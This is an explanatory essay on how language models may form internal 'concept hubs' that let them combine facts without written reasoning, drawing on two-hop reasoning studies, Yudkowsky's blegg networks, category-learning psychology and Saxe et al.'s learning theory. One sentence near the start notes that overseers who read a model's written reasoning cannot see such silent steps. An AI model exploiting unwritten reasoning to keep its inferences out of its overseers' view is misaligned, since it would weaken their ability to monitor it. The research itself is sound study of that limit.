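# When Language Models Form Concept Hubs That Enable Silent Multi-Step Inference

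## What a concept hub is and what silent inference means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can store two facts and still fail to combine them. For example, a model may correctly answer that John Lennon performed the song "Imagine" and that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Yet when asked to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it often gets the answer wrong unless it can first write out the middle step ("the performer of Imagine is John Lennon"). *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses this example to illustrate the gap between answering with and without the written step, which several research groups had already measured.

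Later models fail less often on these questions. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answering without written reasoning, got 60 percent of a new set of two-fact questions right and 34 percent of three-fact questions. Models can therefore make some of these inferences without writing out the steps, but fail at others even when they have all the facts. Silent inference is inference whose intermediate steps a network computes but does not write. The research literature also calls it latent, implicit or no-CoT reasoning.

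One explanation of the unevenness is that a model can use Lennon as the middle step only if it has already formed a concept hub for Lennon, a single internal representation that many cues lead to and that gives access to many properties. If that is right, what a model can work out silently depends on which hubs its training data produced. This matters for safety because people who monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning see only the steps that the systems write.

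### How a model computes an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a stretch of text. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. They don't give the network a list of facts or concepts. The network learns that Lennon married Ono because this helps it predict sentences about Lennon, and if it has a concept of Lennon, it learned that the same way. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), an experiment with invented categories, notes that next-token prediction doesn't explicitly require a model to build categories either, since they are only implicit in which things share which properties.

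The network is a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each input token, and each layer reads these lists and adds to them. Within a layer, attention carries information from one token's position to another's, and the feed-forward network adds information learned in training. In a lecture, Pavlick (2024) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Cats like to drink", where a feed-forward network adds "milk" and "meow" to the information about cats and drinking, and each layer revises a provisional guess at the next token. An internal representation is a pattern in the lists of numbers that stands for something, such as Lennon or the colour red. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it produces one token.

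A chain of thought (CoT) is text in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. These steps help the model compute the answer. Once it has written "John Lennon", the next forward pass takes the name as input and can use every layer to look up Lennon's spouse. A model that must answer immediately has to identify Lennon and look up his spouse in a single pass.

Researchers call each lookup a hop. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* uses the example of the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The first hop leads from the song to Stevie Wonder, and the second from Wonder to his mother. Wonder is the bridge entity, which the question depends on but never names. Each hop draws on an atomic fact, a single stored link between a subject, a relation and an object (for the first hop, "Superstition", singer, Stevie Wonder).

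A forward pass runs through the layers in only one direction, so the order in which the facts are stored matters. Suppose a model looks up the performer of "Imagine" in its twentieth layer, but the fact about Lennon's spouse is stored in its tenth. By the time the model identifies Lennon, it is already past the layer where it could have found Ono. Balesni and colleagues point out that this cannot fully explain the failures. Facts scattered evenly over the layers would fall in the right order about half the time, and more often if the network stores some of them more than once. A model that gets almost none of its two-hop questions right must have some other problem, and the hub hypothesis is a proposed explanation of it.

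### Bleggs, rubes and the node in the middle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, drew the picture behind the hypothesis in 2008, using an imaginary factory from his earlier essay *Disguised Queries*. A worker there sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins, one for bleggs and one for rubes. Bleggs typically are blue, egg-shaped and furred, glow in the dark, and contain vanadium. Rubes typically are red, cube-shaped and smooth, do not glow, and contain palladium. The worker can see some of these features immediately and wants to predict the rest.

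*Neural Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares two networks that could make the prediction. In Network 1, every feature links directly to every other, and no node stands for "blegg". A simple learning rule strengthens the link between two features whenever they occur together, so after enough examples of bleggs, blue raises the expectation of fur, and fur raises the expectation of an egg shape. If the input is a furred, egg-shaped, reddish-purple object, activation passes back and forth along the links until it settles, with "glows" and "vanadium" both high.

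Network 2 has such a node, a central one for the category, and each feature links only to it. Activation flows into this node from the features the worker has observed and then out to the unknown ones, so the network needs no time to settle.

The central node also reduces the number of links needed. Connecting every pair of *N* features directly takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 links, while connecting each feature to a hub takes *N*. For a hundred features, the hub reduces the number of links from 4,950 to 100.

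A small calculation shows what passes through the hub. Suppose that bleggs and rubes are equally common, and that each of three features (round, smooth and bouncy) belongs to 90 percent of bleggs and 10 percent of rubes. These are not the furry bleggs of the original, but nothing hangs on that. The worker sees that an object is round. Round objects are nine times as common among bleggs, so the probability that this is a blegg goes from 0.5 to 0.9. To predict whether it bounces, the worker adds up the two cases, blegg and rube:

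P(bouncy | round) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Now the worker touches the object and finds it smooth as well. The odds in favour of a blegg go from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.988:

P(bouncy | round and smooth) = 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 ≈ 0.89

More cues of the same sort would barely raise the probability that the object bounces, because even an object known to be a blegg bounces only nine times in ten. If the round object had turned out not to be smooth, the two cues would have cancelled, and the probabilities that it was a blegg and that it would bounce would both have been 0.5.

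With one cue, a direct link from "round" to "bouncy" would work just as well, since it would give the same 0.82. The designs give different answers when there are more cues. A network that had only the two direct links, and treated them as independent evidence, would multiply odds of about 4.6 to 1 by 4.6 to 1 and arrive at 0.95, which is too high. Both cues are evidence of bounciness only through what they indicate about the object's kind, so once the kind is nearly settled, a second cue adds little. Yudkowsky describes a related fault in Network 1, where a suspicion that an object glows strengthens the belief that it contains vanadium, which then strengthens the suspicion that it glows.

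The hub is simpler because it assumes that once the kind is known, the features carry no further information about one another. Statisticians call a model built on this assumption naive Bayes. If red objects never glowed, but red furred objects were blegg-like in every other way, Network 1 could record the exception with a strong negative link from red to glowing. Network 2 could not, because it connects features only through the hub. Yudkowsky thinks people miss such exceptions too. A worker would probably not notice that sea-blue bleggs never glow if they came scattered among a hundred other objects. Neither network can handle some other patterns, such as two features that each suggest vanadium when alone but palladium when together.

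It is unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Yudkowsky said that neither diagram was biologically realistic, though he guessed that the brain was closer to the one with the hub. One later commenter on *Neural Categories* thought the cortex was more like a sparsely connected Network 1, and considered the essay's assumptions about neural networks dated because designs that alter the data only slightly at each layer have done well. Another answered that both kinds of link can coexist. Someone who sees a sliver of a soft-drink label probably guesses the rest by first recognising a Coke can, which is inference through a hub. The same person can also sense which colours, dents and makes of car go together without using a category in between, and so be surprised by a battered hot-pink Mercedes. This second view seems the safer starting point for language models, because next-token training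 doesn't force a network to use one design throughout.

### The hub hypothesis

A failed inference prompted the step from bleggs to two-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues had taught models facts about fictional people, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled each fact perfectly but did no better than chance when asked to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing out the intermediate step. The paper conjectures that the first fact teaches the network to produce "Hay" as an output, while the second teaches it to take "Hay" as an input. A silent two-hop question needs both roles in one pass, and the pattern that makes the network print "Hay" may not work for looking up Hay's birthplace. Writing the name down avoids this problem because the network then reads "Hay" as an ordinary input.

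The first comment under the 2025 blog post that presented the paper, also called *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, offered what the commenter called a more intuitive framing. The commenter argued that a model that has met a term in only two facts has probably formed no abstraction for it, because "an abstraction is mostly useful as a hub of different inferences". Something that came up in pretraining, the long initial round of next-token training, would already be an abstraction that the model can easily use. The commenter also suggested training a model on some of the links in a blegg diagram to see whether it fills in the others. The commenter was apparently J Bostock, since the same person described a matching-game experiment in the thread six months later, and Bostock published that experiment in *Which Relations Can Be Generalized Implicitly?*

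By the link counts in the previous section, a hub needs two links to connect two features, where one direct link would do. With three features, the two designs need the same number of links. With four or more, the hub needs fewer, and the saving grows quickly as features are added. Hay has only two features, a spouse and a birthplace, so a hub saves nothing. Counting links greatly simplifies what training does to billions of weights, but it shows why having "only two facts" might matter. Balesni and colleagues had put each fact into 30 different wordings. The hypothesis predicts that extra wordings should help little, because they repeat the same two spokes (a spoke is one feature or fact that links to a hub), and that Hay needs more facts of different kinds.

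By contrast, ordinary text ties the programming language Python to a creator, a release year, a style of programming and much else. A new fact such as "Kevin's favourite programming language is Python" adds only one spoke to this existing hub. Answering "who created Kevin's favourite programming language?" then means following the new spoke to Python and an old one to its creator.

This is largely compatible with the conjecture about outputs and inputs. A hub is a representation that works in both roles, so if the hub is missing, the entity's representations in the two roles won't match. The comment adds a guess about the cause. One of the paper's authors replied that it seemed plausible that a model must meet an entity in different contexts before it represents the entity saliently enough for multi-hop reasoning. Asked elsewhere in the thread why the mismatch doesn't occur for real facts,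 the authors said they had no good explanation, but suggested that the bridge may have to occur in many facts both as subject and as object, or that it may have to occur in other two-hop questions. These are separate conditions. A term could appear in fifty facts but always as the subject, which would satisfy Bostock's version but not the authors' first idea. A term could also appear in many facts in both roles without ever serving as a bridge, which would satisfy their first idea but not their second. Experiments that control the training data can tell these cases apart, and until they do, saying that the model needs a hub doesn't explain what produces one.

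### What counts as a hub

A concept hub is an internal representation that many different cues lead to, from which many properties follow, and which the network uses to reach its answers. For example, "the performer of Imagine", "Paul McCartney's songwriting partner" and "John Lennon" should all lead to the same representation of Lennon. A pattern that responds to many cues but leads to no properties is only a detector. A pattern that yields many properties, but only when the prompt contains one exact name, is closer to a lookup entry for that name.

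The hardest requirement to check is that the model uses the pattern. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information off a network's internal numbers, but a probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the answer. To test for use, researchers can instead swap one pattern for another, such as Stevie Wonder's for Lennon's, while leaving the rest of the computation alone. If the question was about Lennon's spouse or birthplace, the answer should change to Wonder's. A hub should change all the answers that depend on it, so if the swap changes only one of them, the pattern is a link for one purpose.

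This definition allows a hub to be spread over many units. Yudkowsky's diagram has one node in the middle, but in a language model the representation may be a pattern across thousands of numbers, and the same numbers may also be part of many other patterns.

There are two kinds of hub, which the blegg story makes easy to confuse. An entity hub stands for an individual, such as Lennon, Texas or Python. Its cues are mostly names and descriptions, and it yields facts specific to that individual. For example, Lennon's spouse in 1970 was Yoko Ono, which nobody could infer from statistics about musicians. A category hub stands for a kind, such as bird or blegg. Its cues are features, and it supports probabilistic inferences that extend to new members of the category. Yudkowsky's other example is Socrates, who walked upright, spoke Greek and had broad nails. An observer concludes from these cues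 that Socrates is human, and from "human" that he is mortal, without considering how closely speaking Greek correlates with mortality.

The difference matters for the hypothesis because Bostock used a category to explain a failure with an entity. A category hub can form from regularities across many objects. If a thousand objects are round, smooth and bouncy, a network can learn that these features occur together. Hay is a single individual, so a hub for Hay would have to form because Hay recurs in different facts, and it is not obvious that training handles that kind of recurrence the way it handles correlated features. The analogy is reasonable, but evidence about categories supports the claim about entities only indirectly.

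A hub also differs from a chain of facts, though both can link the same two ends. Bostock gives the example of a game in which a dog, the colour red and the number five all belong to one set. Someone who knows that dog goes with red, and red with five, can get from dog to five through red. A model with a representation of the set can go from dog to the set and from the set to five, and it can link any other pair in the same two steps, however many categories the game has. "John's father's sister's landlord" can't be shortened this way, because each relation leads to a new person who must be looked up. A hub for each person would make each step possible but would not shorten the chain.

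### Right answers without a hub

A correct silent answer does not show that a hub produced it. There are at least three other ways to get there.

A model may have memorised a shortcut between the question's subject and its answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which hosted them in 1984. A model could get this right without representing the year internally, either because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear in the same texts or because "United States" is a common answer to questions about countries. Balesni and colleagues suspect that when both facts appear in one training document, a model similarly learns to predict the answer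 directly from the subject. Such a shortcut depends little on what the question asks, and would produce the same country for many other questions about the same actress.

The network may instead have a direct link between two features, like the links in Network 1. A link from "round" to "bouncy" is more than a memorised pair, since it works for round objects that were not in the training data. It also gives the same 0.82 as the hub, so no test with a single familiar cue can distinguish the two. A test can distinguish them by using a pair of features that never appeared together in training. Each direct link has to be learned separately, so a network trained without "round" and "bouncy" together has no link between them. A network with a hub can still infer "bouncy" from "round" through the spokes that connect each feature to the hub.

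Lastly, the network may have stored the conclusion during training. A web page very likely states that the singer of "Imagine" was married to Yoko Ono, and a model that learned this sentence can produce the two-hop answer with a single lookup, like any other atomic fact. Unlike a shortcut, a stored conclusion depends on the relation in the question, so rewording the question or asking about a different relation will not expose it. Training could conceivably also store a conclusion that no page states. Learning about Russ's marriage when the weights already hold Hay's birthplace might attach that birthplace to Russ, in which case the inference took place before anyone asked the question. Using facts about fictional people rules out the web page but not this last possibility. Swapping the bridge addresses both. If the answer to the question about "Imagine" stays Yoko Ono after someone else's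 pattern has replaced Lennon's, the network did not go through Lennon to find it.

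## How correlated features give rise to a category

A hub for bleggs is useful only if blue things tend to be egg-shaped and furred. If ten yes-or-no features occurred in all 1,024 combinations equally often, knowing that an object was blue would not help predict its other nine features, so a hub would have no information to pass on.

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that the world people perceive contains correlated features, meaning features that tend to occur together. For example, animals with feathers are much more likely to have wings than animals with fur are. Rosch held that basic categories, the ones people find most natural to use, follow these groups of correlated features. "Bird" is a basic category, between the broader "animal" and the narrower "robin". This is a claim about minds as well as about the world, because correlated features could be common without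 anyone learning that they go together.

### Whether people learn the correlations

Medin and colleagues tested this in 1982 with invented diseases. Participants read case studies in which some symptoms went together and others varied independently. They then judged which of two new patients was more likely to have the disease, or which of two diseases a patient had. Participants took into account whether the linked symptoms appeared together, which someone who just adds up the evidence from each symptom would ignore.

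Early evidence from real categories was negative. In 1984, Malt and Smith studied typicality, the degree to which people consider something a good example of its category (a sparrow is a more typical bird than a penguin). They found no evidence that correlated properties predict typicality better than the individual properties do, according to *Correlated Properties in Artifact and Natural Kind Concepts* (McRae, 1992).

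This is less of a problem for hubs than it seems. In the calculation with round, smooth and bouncy bleggs, each feature the worker observes multiplies the odds of a blegg by nine, whatever the other features are. A learner with a hub could therefore judge typicality by adding up features, without giving extra weight to pairs. The correlations would explain why the learner has the category, but they would not show up in the typicality ratings.

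McRae measured speed instead. He had 300 people list the properties of 190 animals, plants and manufactured objects, and calculated from the lists which properties go together. Being hunted by people, for example, correlates strongly with other properties of deer, such as having antlers and living in the woods, but only weakly with the properties of ducks. Twenty students then saw the name of a thing followed by a property, and pressed a key to say whether the thing had that property. They took 820 milliseconds on average and made 4.3 percent errors when the property correlated strongly with the thing's other properties, compared with 912 milliseconds and 13.0 percent errors when the correlations were weak. McRae had matched the two sets for how often people mention the property, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the difference.

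A second experiment gave a more mixed result. McRae measured how much briefly seeing one word, such as "eagle", speeds up a decision about a similar one, such as "hawk". Over all the word pairs, correlated properties added nothing to what individual properties predicted. For living things, they explained 21 percent of the remaining variation, but that analysis used only 34 pairs. The effect may have appeared there because living things have more correlated properties, with 10.9 percent of their property pairs correlating significantly, against 5.8 percent for manufactured objects.

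These experiments suggest that people store correlations, but not that they store them in a hub. McRae's explanation was pattern completion, in which thinking of one property activates the properties that go with it. He was building a Hopfield network to explore this idea. Such a network links features directly to one another, much like Yudkowsky's Network 1.

Billman and Knutson (1996), in *Unsupervised Concept-Learning and Value Systematicity*, proposed that people learn a correlation more easily if it belongs to a system, so that a feature that predicts one other feature also predicts more. Their participants studied pictures of imaginary animals that varied in seven ways, including the head, the tail and the time of day, without being told that there were categories to find. They then saw pairs of new animals, each with two features covered, and chose the one more like those they had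 studied. Only one animal in each pair preserved a correlation from the study phase.

In one experiment, one group saw animals with a single pair of correlated features, and another saw animals in which four features all went together. The first group chose correctly 62 percent of the time and the second 73 percent, where guessing would give 50. But four features that go together make six correlated pairs, so the second group had more correlations to find. The next experiment gave both groups three correlations. One group saw three separate pairs, such as head with body and texture with tail, and scored 66 percent. The other saw the three pairs within a single set of three features and scored 77 percent. A learner who recorded each pair separately should have done equally well on both, so the participants must have benefited from the correlations sharing features. A hub would provide that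 benefit, though a network of direct links that reinforce one another might too.

Psychologists later found that people who practised filling in an item's missing features became sensitive to correlations within a category, while people who practised naming the item's category did not. Next-token prediction is more like filling in missing features than naming categories, which is a modest reason to expect language models to pick up the correlations.

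### The pattern that one hub leaves in data

If features depend on one hidden kind, their correlations have a recognisable form. Suppose that four features, A, B, C and D, each correlate 0.8 with the kind, as the features in the blegg calculation did, and are related to each other only through it. The correlation between any two of them is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

Now compare a chain, in which A is linked to B, B to C, and C to D, each with a correlation of 0.8. There is no hub, and correlations weaken with distance: 0.64 for features two links apart and about 0.51 for A and D. Four features can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two correlations in each split separates the structures:

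| Product of correlations | One hub | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| AB × CD | 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41 | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 |
| AC × BD | 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41 | 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41 |
| AD × BC | 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41 | 0.51 × 0.80 ≈ 0.41 |

With a hub, all three products are equal, even if some features indicate the kind better than others. If the four features correlate with the kind at strengths *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each product contains all four numbers once, so it equals *abcd*.

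The test needs at least four features. With only A, B and C in the chain, the correlations are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64, the same as if B were the hub. Even with four features, equal products don't prove that a hidden kind exists, because six direct links of equal strength, one for each pair, would also produce them. A hub is the simpler explanation because it accounts for the same correlations with four links. Such data make a hub useful, but whether a network builds one depends on how it learns.

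### How training finds the shared structure

In a 2004 book, *Semantic Cognition*, Timothy Rogers and James McClelland showed that categories can emerge from gradient descent, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, even though it has no step for finding them. They trained a network to predict the properties of animals and plants, and tracked the representations in its hidden layer, the layer between input and output. The network first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and only later individual species. Rogers and McClelland attributed this to coherent covariation, the tendency of sets of features to vary together across many items. Errors on such features push the hidden layer's weights in the same direction, whereas errors on an isolated feature are not reinforced by errors on others.

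Their evidence came from simulations, so it was hard to tell which details of the data or network mattered. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out the mathematics for a simpler case. Their network passes an item through one set of weights to a hidden layer, then through a second set to predict the item's features. The network is linear, meaning each layer only multiplies and adds. A single set of weights could therefore compute anything the two sets compute together, so the hidden layer changes only how the network learns.

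One of their datasets is small enough to write out in full, with a 1 where an item has a feature:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, rewrites any such table as a sum of simpler patterns called modes. Each mode pairs a set of scores for the items with a set of scores for the features. In the animal–plant mode, for example, the canary and salmon have positive scores and the oak and rose have negative ones, while "moves" is positive and "has roots" is negative. A mode's singular value, *s*, measures its strength in the table. Here *s* is about 2.65 for the mode that all four items share, 1.73 for the animal–plant mode, and 1 for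 each of the bird–fish and tree–flower modes.

Saxe and colleagues proved that a network which starts with very small weights learns these modes almost independently of one another. If *a* is how much of a mode the network has learned so far, then *a* grows at the rate 2*a*(*s* − *a*)/τ, where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. Solving this gives the learning curve of the mode, starting from a small value *a*₀:

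*a*(*t*) = *s* / (1 + (*s*/*a*₀ − 1) e^(−2*st*/τ))

The curve is S-shaped. A mode has to pass through both sets of weights, and each set learns in proportion to the strength of the other, so while both are close to zero almost nothing happens. Once they begin to grow, they speed each other up until little error remains. The time needed to get from a tiny starting value ε to within ε of *s* is approximately

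*t* ≈ (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε)

The logarithm changes slowly, so learning time is roughly proportional to 1/*s*, and the network learns strong modes first. Without a hidden layer, learning time is τ ln(*s*/ε), so the network learns all the modes at about the same time.

The effect is larger when items share more features. Suppose four items share nine features and each has one feature of its own. The squared singular value of the shared mode is 4 × 9 + 1 = 37, so *s* is about 6.1. The other three modes, which distinguish the items, each have an *s* of 1. With a starting value of 0.0001, the formula gives a learning time of about 1.8τ for the shared mode and 9.2τ for the others. For most of the training, then, the network has learned what the four items have in common but cannot tell them apart. All four items produce the same hidden pattern, from which the network predicts the nine shared features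 at full strength and each of the four individual features at quarter strength. The network therefore does most of what a category hub needs to do, since it maps four cues to one representation and predicts many features from it.

More generally, if *n* items share *k* features and each has one feature of its own, the shared mode has an *s* of √(*nk* + 1), so adding items strengthens the mode just as adding shared features does. A narrow hidden layer favours the shared structure even more. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* points out that a network with fewer hidden units than the data have modes learns only the strongest modes. With a single hidden unit, the network in this example would learn the category but not the differences between individual items.

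The order of learning also produces temporary mistakes. In the table above, the canary flies and the salmon doesn't, but the network learns what the two have in common before it learns how they differ. If the network finished learning each mode before starting the next, its prediction that salmon fly would rise from 0 to 0.25 with the mode shared by all four items and to 0.5 with the animal–plant mode, then return to 0 with the bird–fish mode. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones, which the children cannot have learned from observation. A network without a hidden layer never makes this kind of mistake.

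The same hidden patterns determine how far a new fact spreads. Suppose the trained network learns that canaries have some new property by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. It will then also predict the property for other items, to the extent that their hidden patterns resemble the canary's. According to the formula for this spread, a network that has learned only the mode shared by all four items in the small dataset extends the property fully to all of them. Once it has learned the animal–plant mode, it still extends the property fully to salmon, but only at a strength of 0.21 to oaks. At the end of training, the strengths are 0.37 for salmon and 0.14 for oaks. Children's inductive projection, or extension of a property from some things to others, narrows similarly as they grow older.

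Some of this carries over to nonlinear networks. *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition* followed AlexNet, an image-recognition network, as it learned to label photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. After one pass through the data, the network labelled 8.9 percent of images correctly, compared with 51 percent at the end of training. But the similarities among its representations of 19 broad groups, such as birds and devices, already correlated 0.65 with the groups' arrangement in WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. Finer distinctions, such as between cranes and flamingos, took about 40 passes to level off. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) likewise attributes the hierarchical arrangement of concepts in language models to which words appear together.

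### How much noise a category can survive

In the small examples, every member of a category has all of the category's shared features. Members of real categories can lack some of these features, and they are mixed in with many unrelated things. Psychologists had also noticed a circularity in Rosch's account, since working out which items belong to a category requires knowing which features matter, which in turn requires knowing which items belong.

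Saxe and colleagues studied this with a category hidden in a large random table of *N* items and *M* features. The category consists of *n* items and *k* features. Its members have each of these features with probability *p*, while everywhere else in the table features occur with a lower probability *q*. How well the network recovers the category depends on a single number, which they call category coherence:

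*C* = [(*p* − *q*)² / (*q*(1 − *q*))] × *nk* / √(*NM*)

The part in square brackets is a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares how much more common the features are inside the category with how much they vary outside it. The rest compares the size of the category with the size of the table. The network learns the category only if *C* is above 1, and learns it better as *C* grows. The circularity disappears because the network learns the item scores and feature scores together, and a slight improvement in either helps the other.

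For example, in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features has *C* above 1 only if its signal-to-noise ratio is above about 0.79. If unrelated features occur 10 percent of the time, this requires members to have each of the category's features more than about 37 percent of the time. That threshold rises to about 94 percent if unrelated features occur half the time.

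Saxe and colleagues call the threshold "strikingly permissive" and say that at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a network can easily learn this category, which makes up only a tiny part of the table. That seems too generous. At that ratio, *C* is about 1.26, and their formulas give a squared overlap of only about 0.2 between the patterns the network learns and the true category, where 1 is a perfect match. Doubling the category to 80 items and 80 features raises the overlap to about 0.8. A network can therefore detect a small, noisy category well before it represents the category accurately. The threshold is also exact only for very large tables and is a guide for smaller ones.

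For categories that overlap or nest inside one another, they define coherence as the singular value of the corresponding mode, so it depends on everything else in the data. If the canary and the rose also share a feature, such as being brightly coloured, the finer modes in the small dataset change. One now separates bright things from dull ones and groups the salmon with the oak, although none of the salmon's own features have changed.

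This definition fits Rosch's basic categories only under an extra condition. In a simple hierarchy the broadest distinction always has the largest singular value, so the network should learn "animal" before "bird". But people learn and use names such as "bird" more quickly. Saxe and colleagues show that the network can learn the middle level first if categories at that level have opposing features, so that features common in one category are rare in its neighbours. They also note that the preference for basic names is found mostly in older children and adults, while infants seem to make the broadest distinctions first. Correlated features can therefore explain why categories exist, but they don't fully explain which ones people prefer. Some psychologists think that shared explanations also hold categories together.

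### What linear networks leave out

A linear network can only add up the contributions of its inputs, so it fails on the same vanadium-and-palladium pattern as Yudkowsky's two networks. Saxe and colleagues also list abilities their model lacks, including inferring causes, adjusting to context, and tracking who plays which role in an event. Language needs all of these. "Hay is Russ's spouse" and "Russ is Hay's boss" mention the same two people, but a model has to use different facts about them.

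The learning curves also assume that the network starts with almost no knowledge. Saxe and colleagues warn that learning can look very different in a network that has already learned a lot. Pretraining starts from random weights, so the theory is at least a reasonable first guess there. It is a much weaker guide to what happened when Balesni and colleagues added facts about Russ and Hay to a pretrained model.

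The linear theory's biggest gap concerns entity hubs. The theory explains how many items can come to share one hidden pattern, but not how one individual's roles as input and answer could. Each item has its own input from the start, so the network never has to learn that different cues refer to the same canary. The canary is also always an input and never an answer, whereas Hay has to be both.

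## Why some categories support inference better than others

Correlated features give a learner a reason to group canaries with robins. The group becomes useful when the learner finds out something new about canaries and has to decide whether it is also true of robins. People make such inferences constantly. They extend almost any new property across some categories but few across others, and they hardly extend some properties at all.

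The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its modern form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). The fact that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a good reason to expect that other pieces do, but the fact that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to expect that the other men are. Both inferences have the same form, from one case to others in the same group, so something else must make the first one better. Goodman called properties like conductivity projectable.

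Goodman illustrated the point with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if the first is true, emeralds first examined after that date will be green, and if the second is true, they will be blue. Examining more emeralds before the date doesn't settle which is right. Goodman's answer was that people have long used "green" to make predictions and have never used "grue" that way, which he called a difference in entrenchment.

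People also have general beliefs, which Goodman called overhypotheses, about which properties vary within which groups. *Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit, 2000) gives the example of someone who believes that either all samples of a particular metal conduct electricity or none do, without knowing which is true. In a 1983 experiment by Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined finding things on a remote island. After hearing that one sample of a substance called floridium conducted electricity, they expected nearly all floridium to do so, but they were unwilling to conclude much about the rest of the Barratos tribe after hearing that one member was obese. They did generalise from one Barratos to the others about skin colour, so they were not cautious about the tribe in general.

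A learner can acquire an overhypothesis from very few examples. Waxman and colleagues told four-year-olds that one breed of dog finds birds and another pulls sleds, and then that a dog of a third breed helps look after sheep. The children tended to restrict this last fact to the third breed. Without the first two examples, children extended new facts about a breed to other dogs too.

Goodman's problem does not arise in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, because whoever builds the table of items and features chooses the features in advance, including ones like "has roots" and leaving out ones like "grue". The theory explains which categories emerge from those features, but not why they were the right features to include.

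### Similarity and explanation

In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made a related objection to the view, common among psychologists, that a category is coherent because its members are similar. They pointed out that any two things are similar in endlessly many ways. A plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on. Whether they count as similar depends on which attributes matter and how much. If the attributes that matter are the ones relevant to the category, the explanation is circular, because it assumes the category it was meant to explain.

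The objection also applies to correlations, because there are far too many for a learner to check. Murphy and Medin thought that people use knowledge of how features depend on one another to pick out the correlations worth noticing. Wings, feathers and light bones go together because they all help a bird to fly. People can even use such knowledge to categorize something that matches none of a category's stored features. A guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed is probably drunk, although few people have stored that behavior as a feature of drunkenness. Murphy and Medin called this knowledge a theory, in a loose sense that includes everyday explanations.

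This disagrees with the purely statistical view, and experiments can test the difference. Saxe and colleagues calculate coherence from how often features occur, so two categories with the same frequencies must be equally coherent. Rehder and Ross, in *Abstract coherent categories*, compared categories that had the same features and statistical structure, but combined the features in ways that either made sense or didn't. One item in a sensible category was a machine that operates on the surface of the water, absorbs spilled oil and has a spongy coating. Other members of its category had different tools for different jobs in different places, and shared only the fact that the tool suited the job. Over four experiments, people learned the sensible categories more easily. They also accepted new members with features they had never seen, if those features fitted together.

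The result rules out the idea that only the statistics of the training examples matter. It is weaker evidence that explanations are something other than statistics, because participants already knew that sponges soak up liquids, and they may have learned this from correlations too. Rogers and McClelland defended a similar view. The sensible and senseless categories would be equally hard for a network starting from random weights. A language model already trained on a lot of text about sponges is more like the participants.

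In *Category Coherence and Category-Based Property Induction* (2004), Bob Rehder and Reid Hastie varied whether people had causal explanations for a category's features. Participants learned about invented categories, such as a species called Kehoe ants. Some learned that the ants' typical features cause one another (blood high in iron sulfate causes a hyperactive immune system, for instance), while others learned the features without any causal links. When participants then heard that one ant had a new property, those who knew of causal links expected it in more of the other ants. This advantage disappeared or reversed if the ant had the cause but lacked the effect. Rehder and Hastie concluded that the coherence that supports projection belongs to individual members, not to the category as a whole. Participants also judged an ant whose features fit the causal links to be a better member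 of the species, and this accounted for the effect on projection. A hub would work in roughly this way, with the observed features determining how well the ant fits the kind and that fit determining how far its new property extends.

Explanations can also override similarity. Heit recounts that people are more convinced that German shepherds can bite through barbed wire when told that poodles can than when told that Dobermans can. Dobermans are more like German shepherds, but if even a poodle can do it, a German shepherd surely can. (Heit notes that people may instead be silently adding another strong dog, such as a Rottweiler, to the evidence, in which case a poodle adds more variety than a Doberman would.) In experiments by Steven Sloman, people told that ex-convicts get jobs as bodyguards readily inferred that war veterans do too, but people told that many ex-convicts are unemployed were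 less willing to infer the same about war veterans. Toughness explains why both groups get hired as bodyguards, while the causes of their unemployment probably differ.

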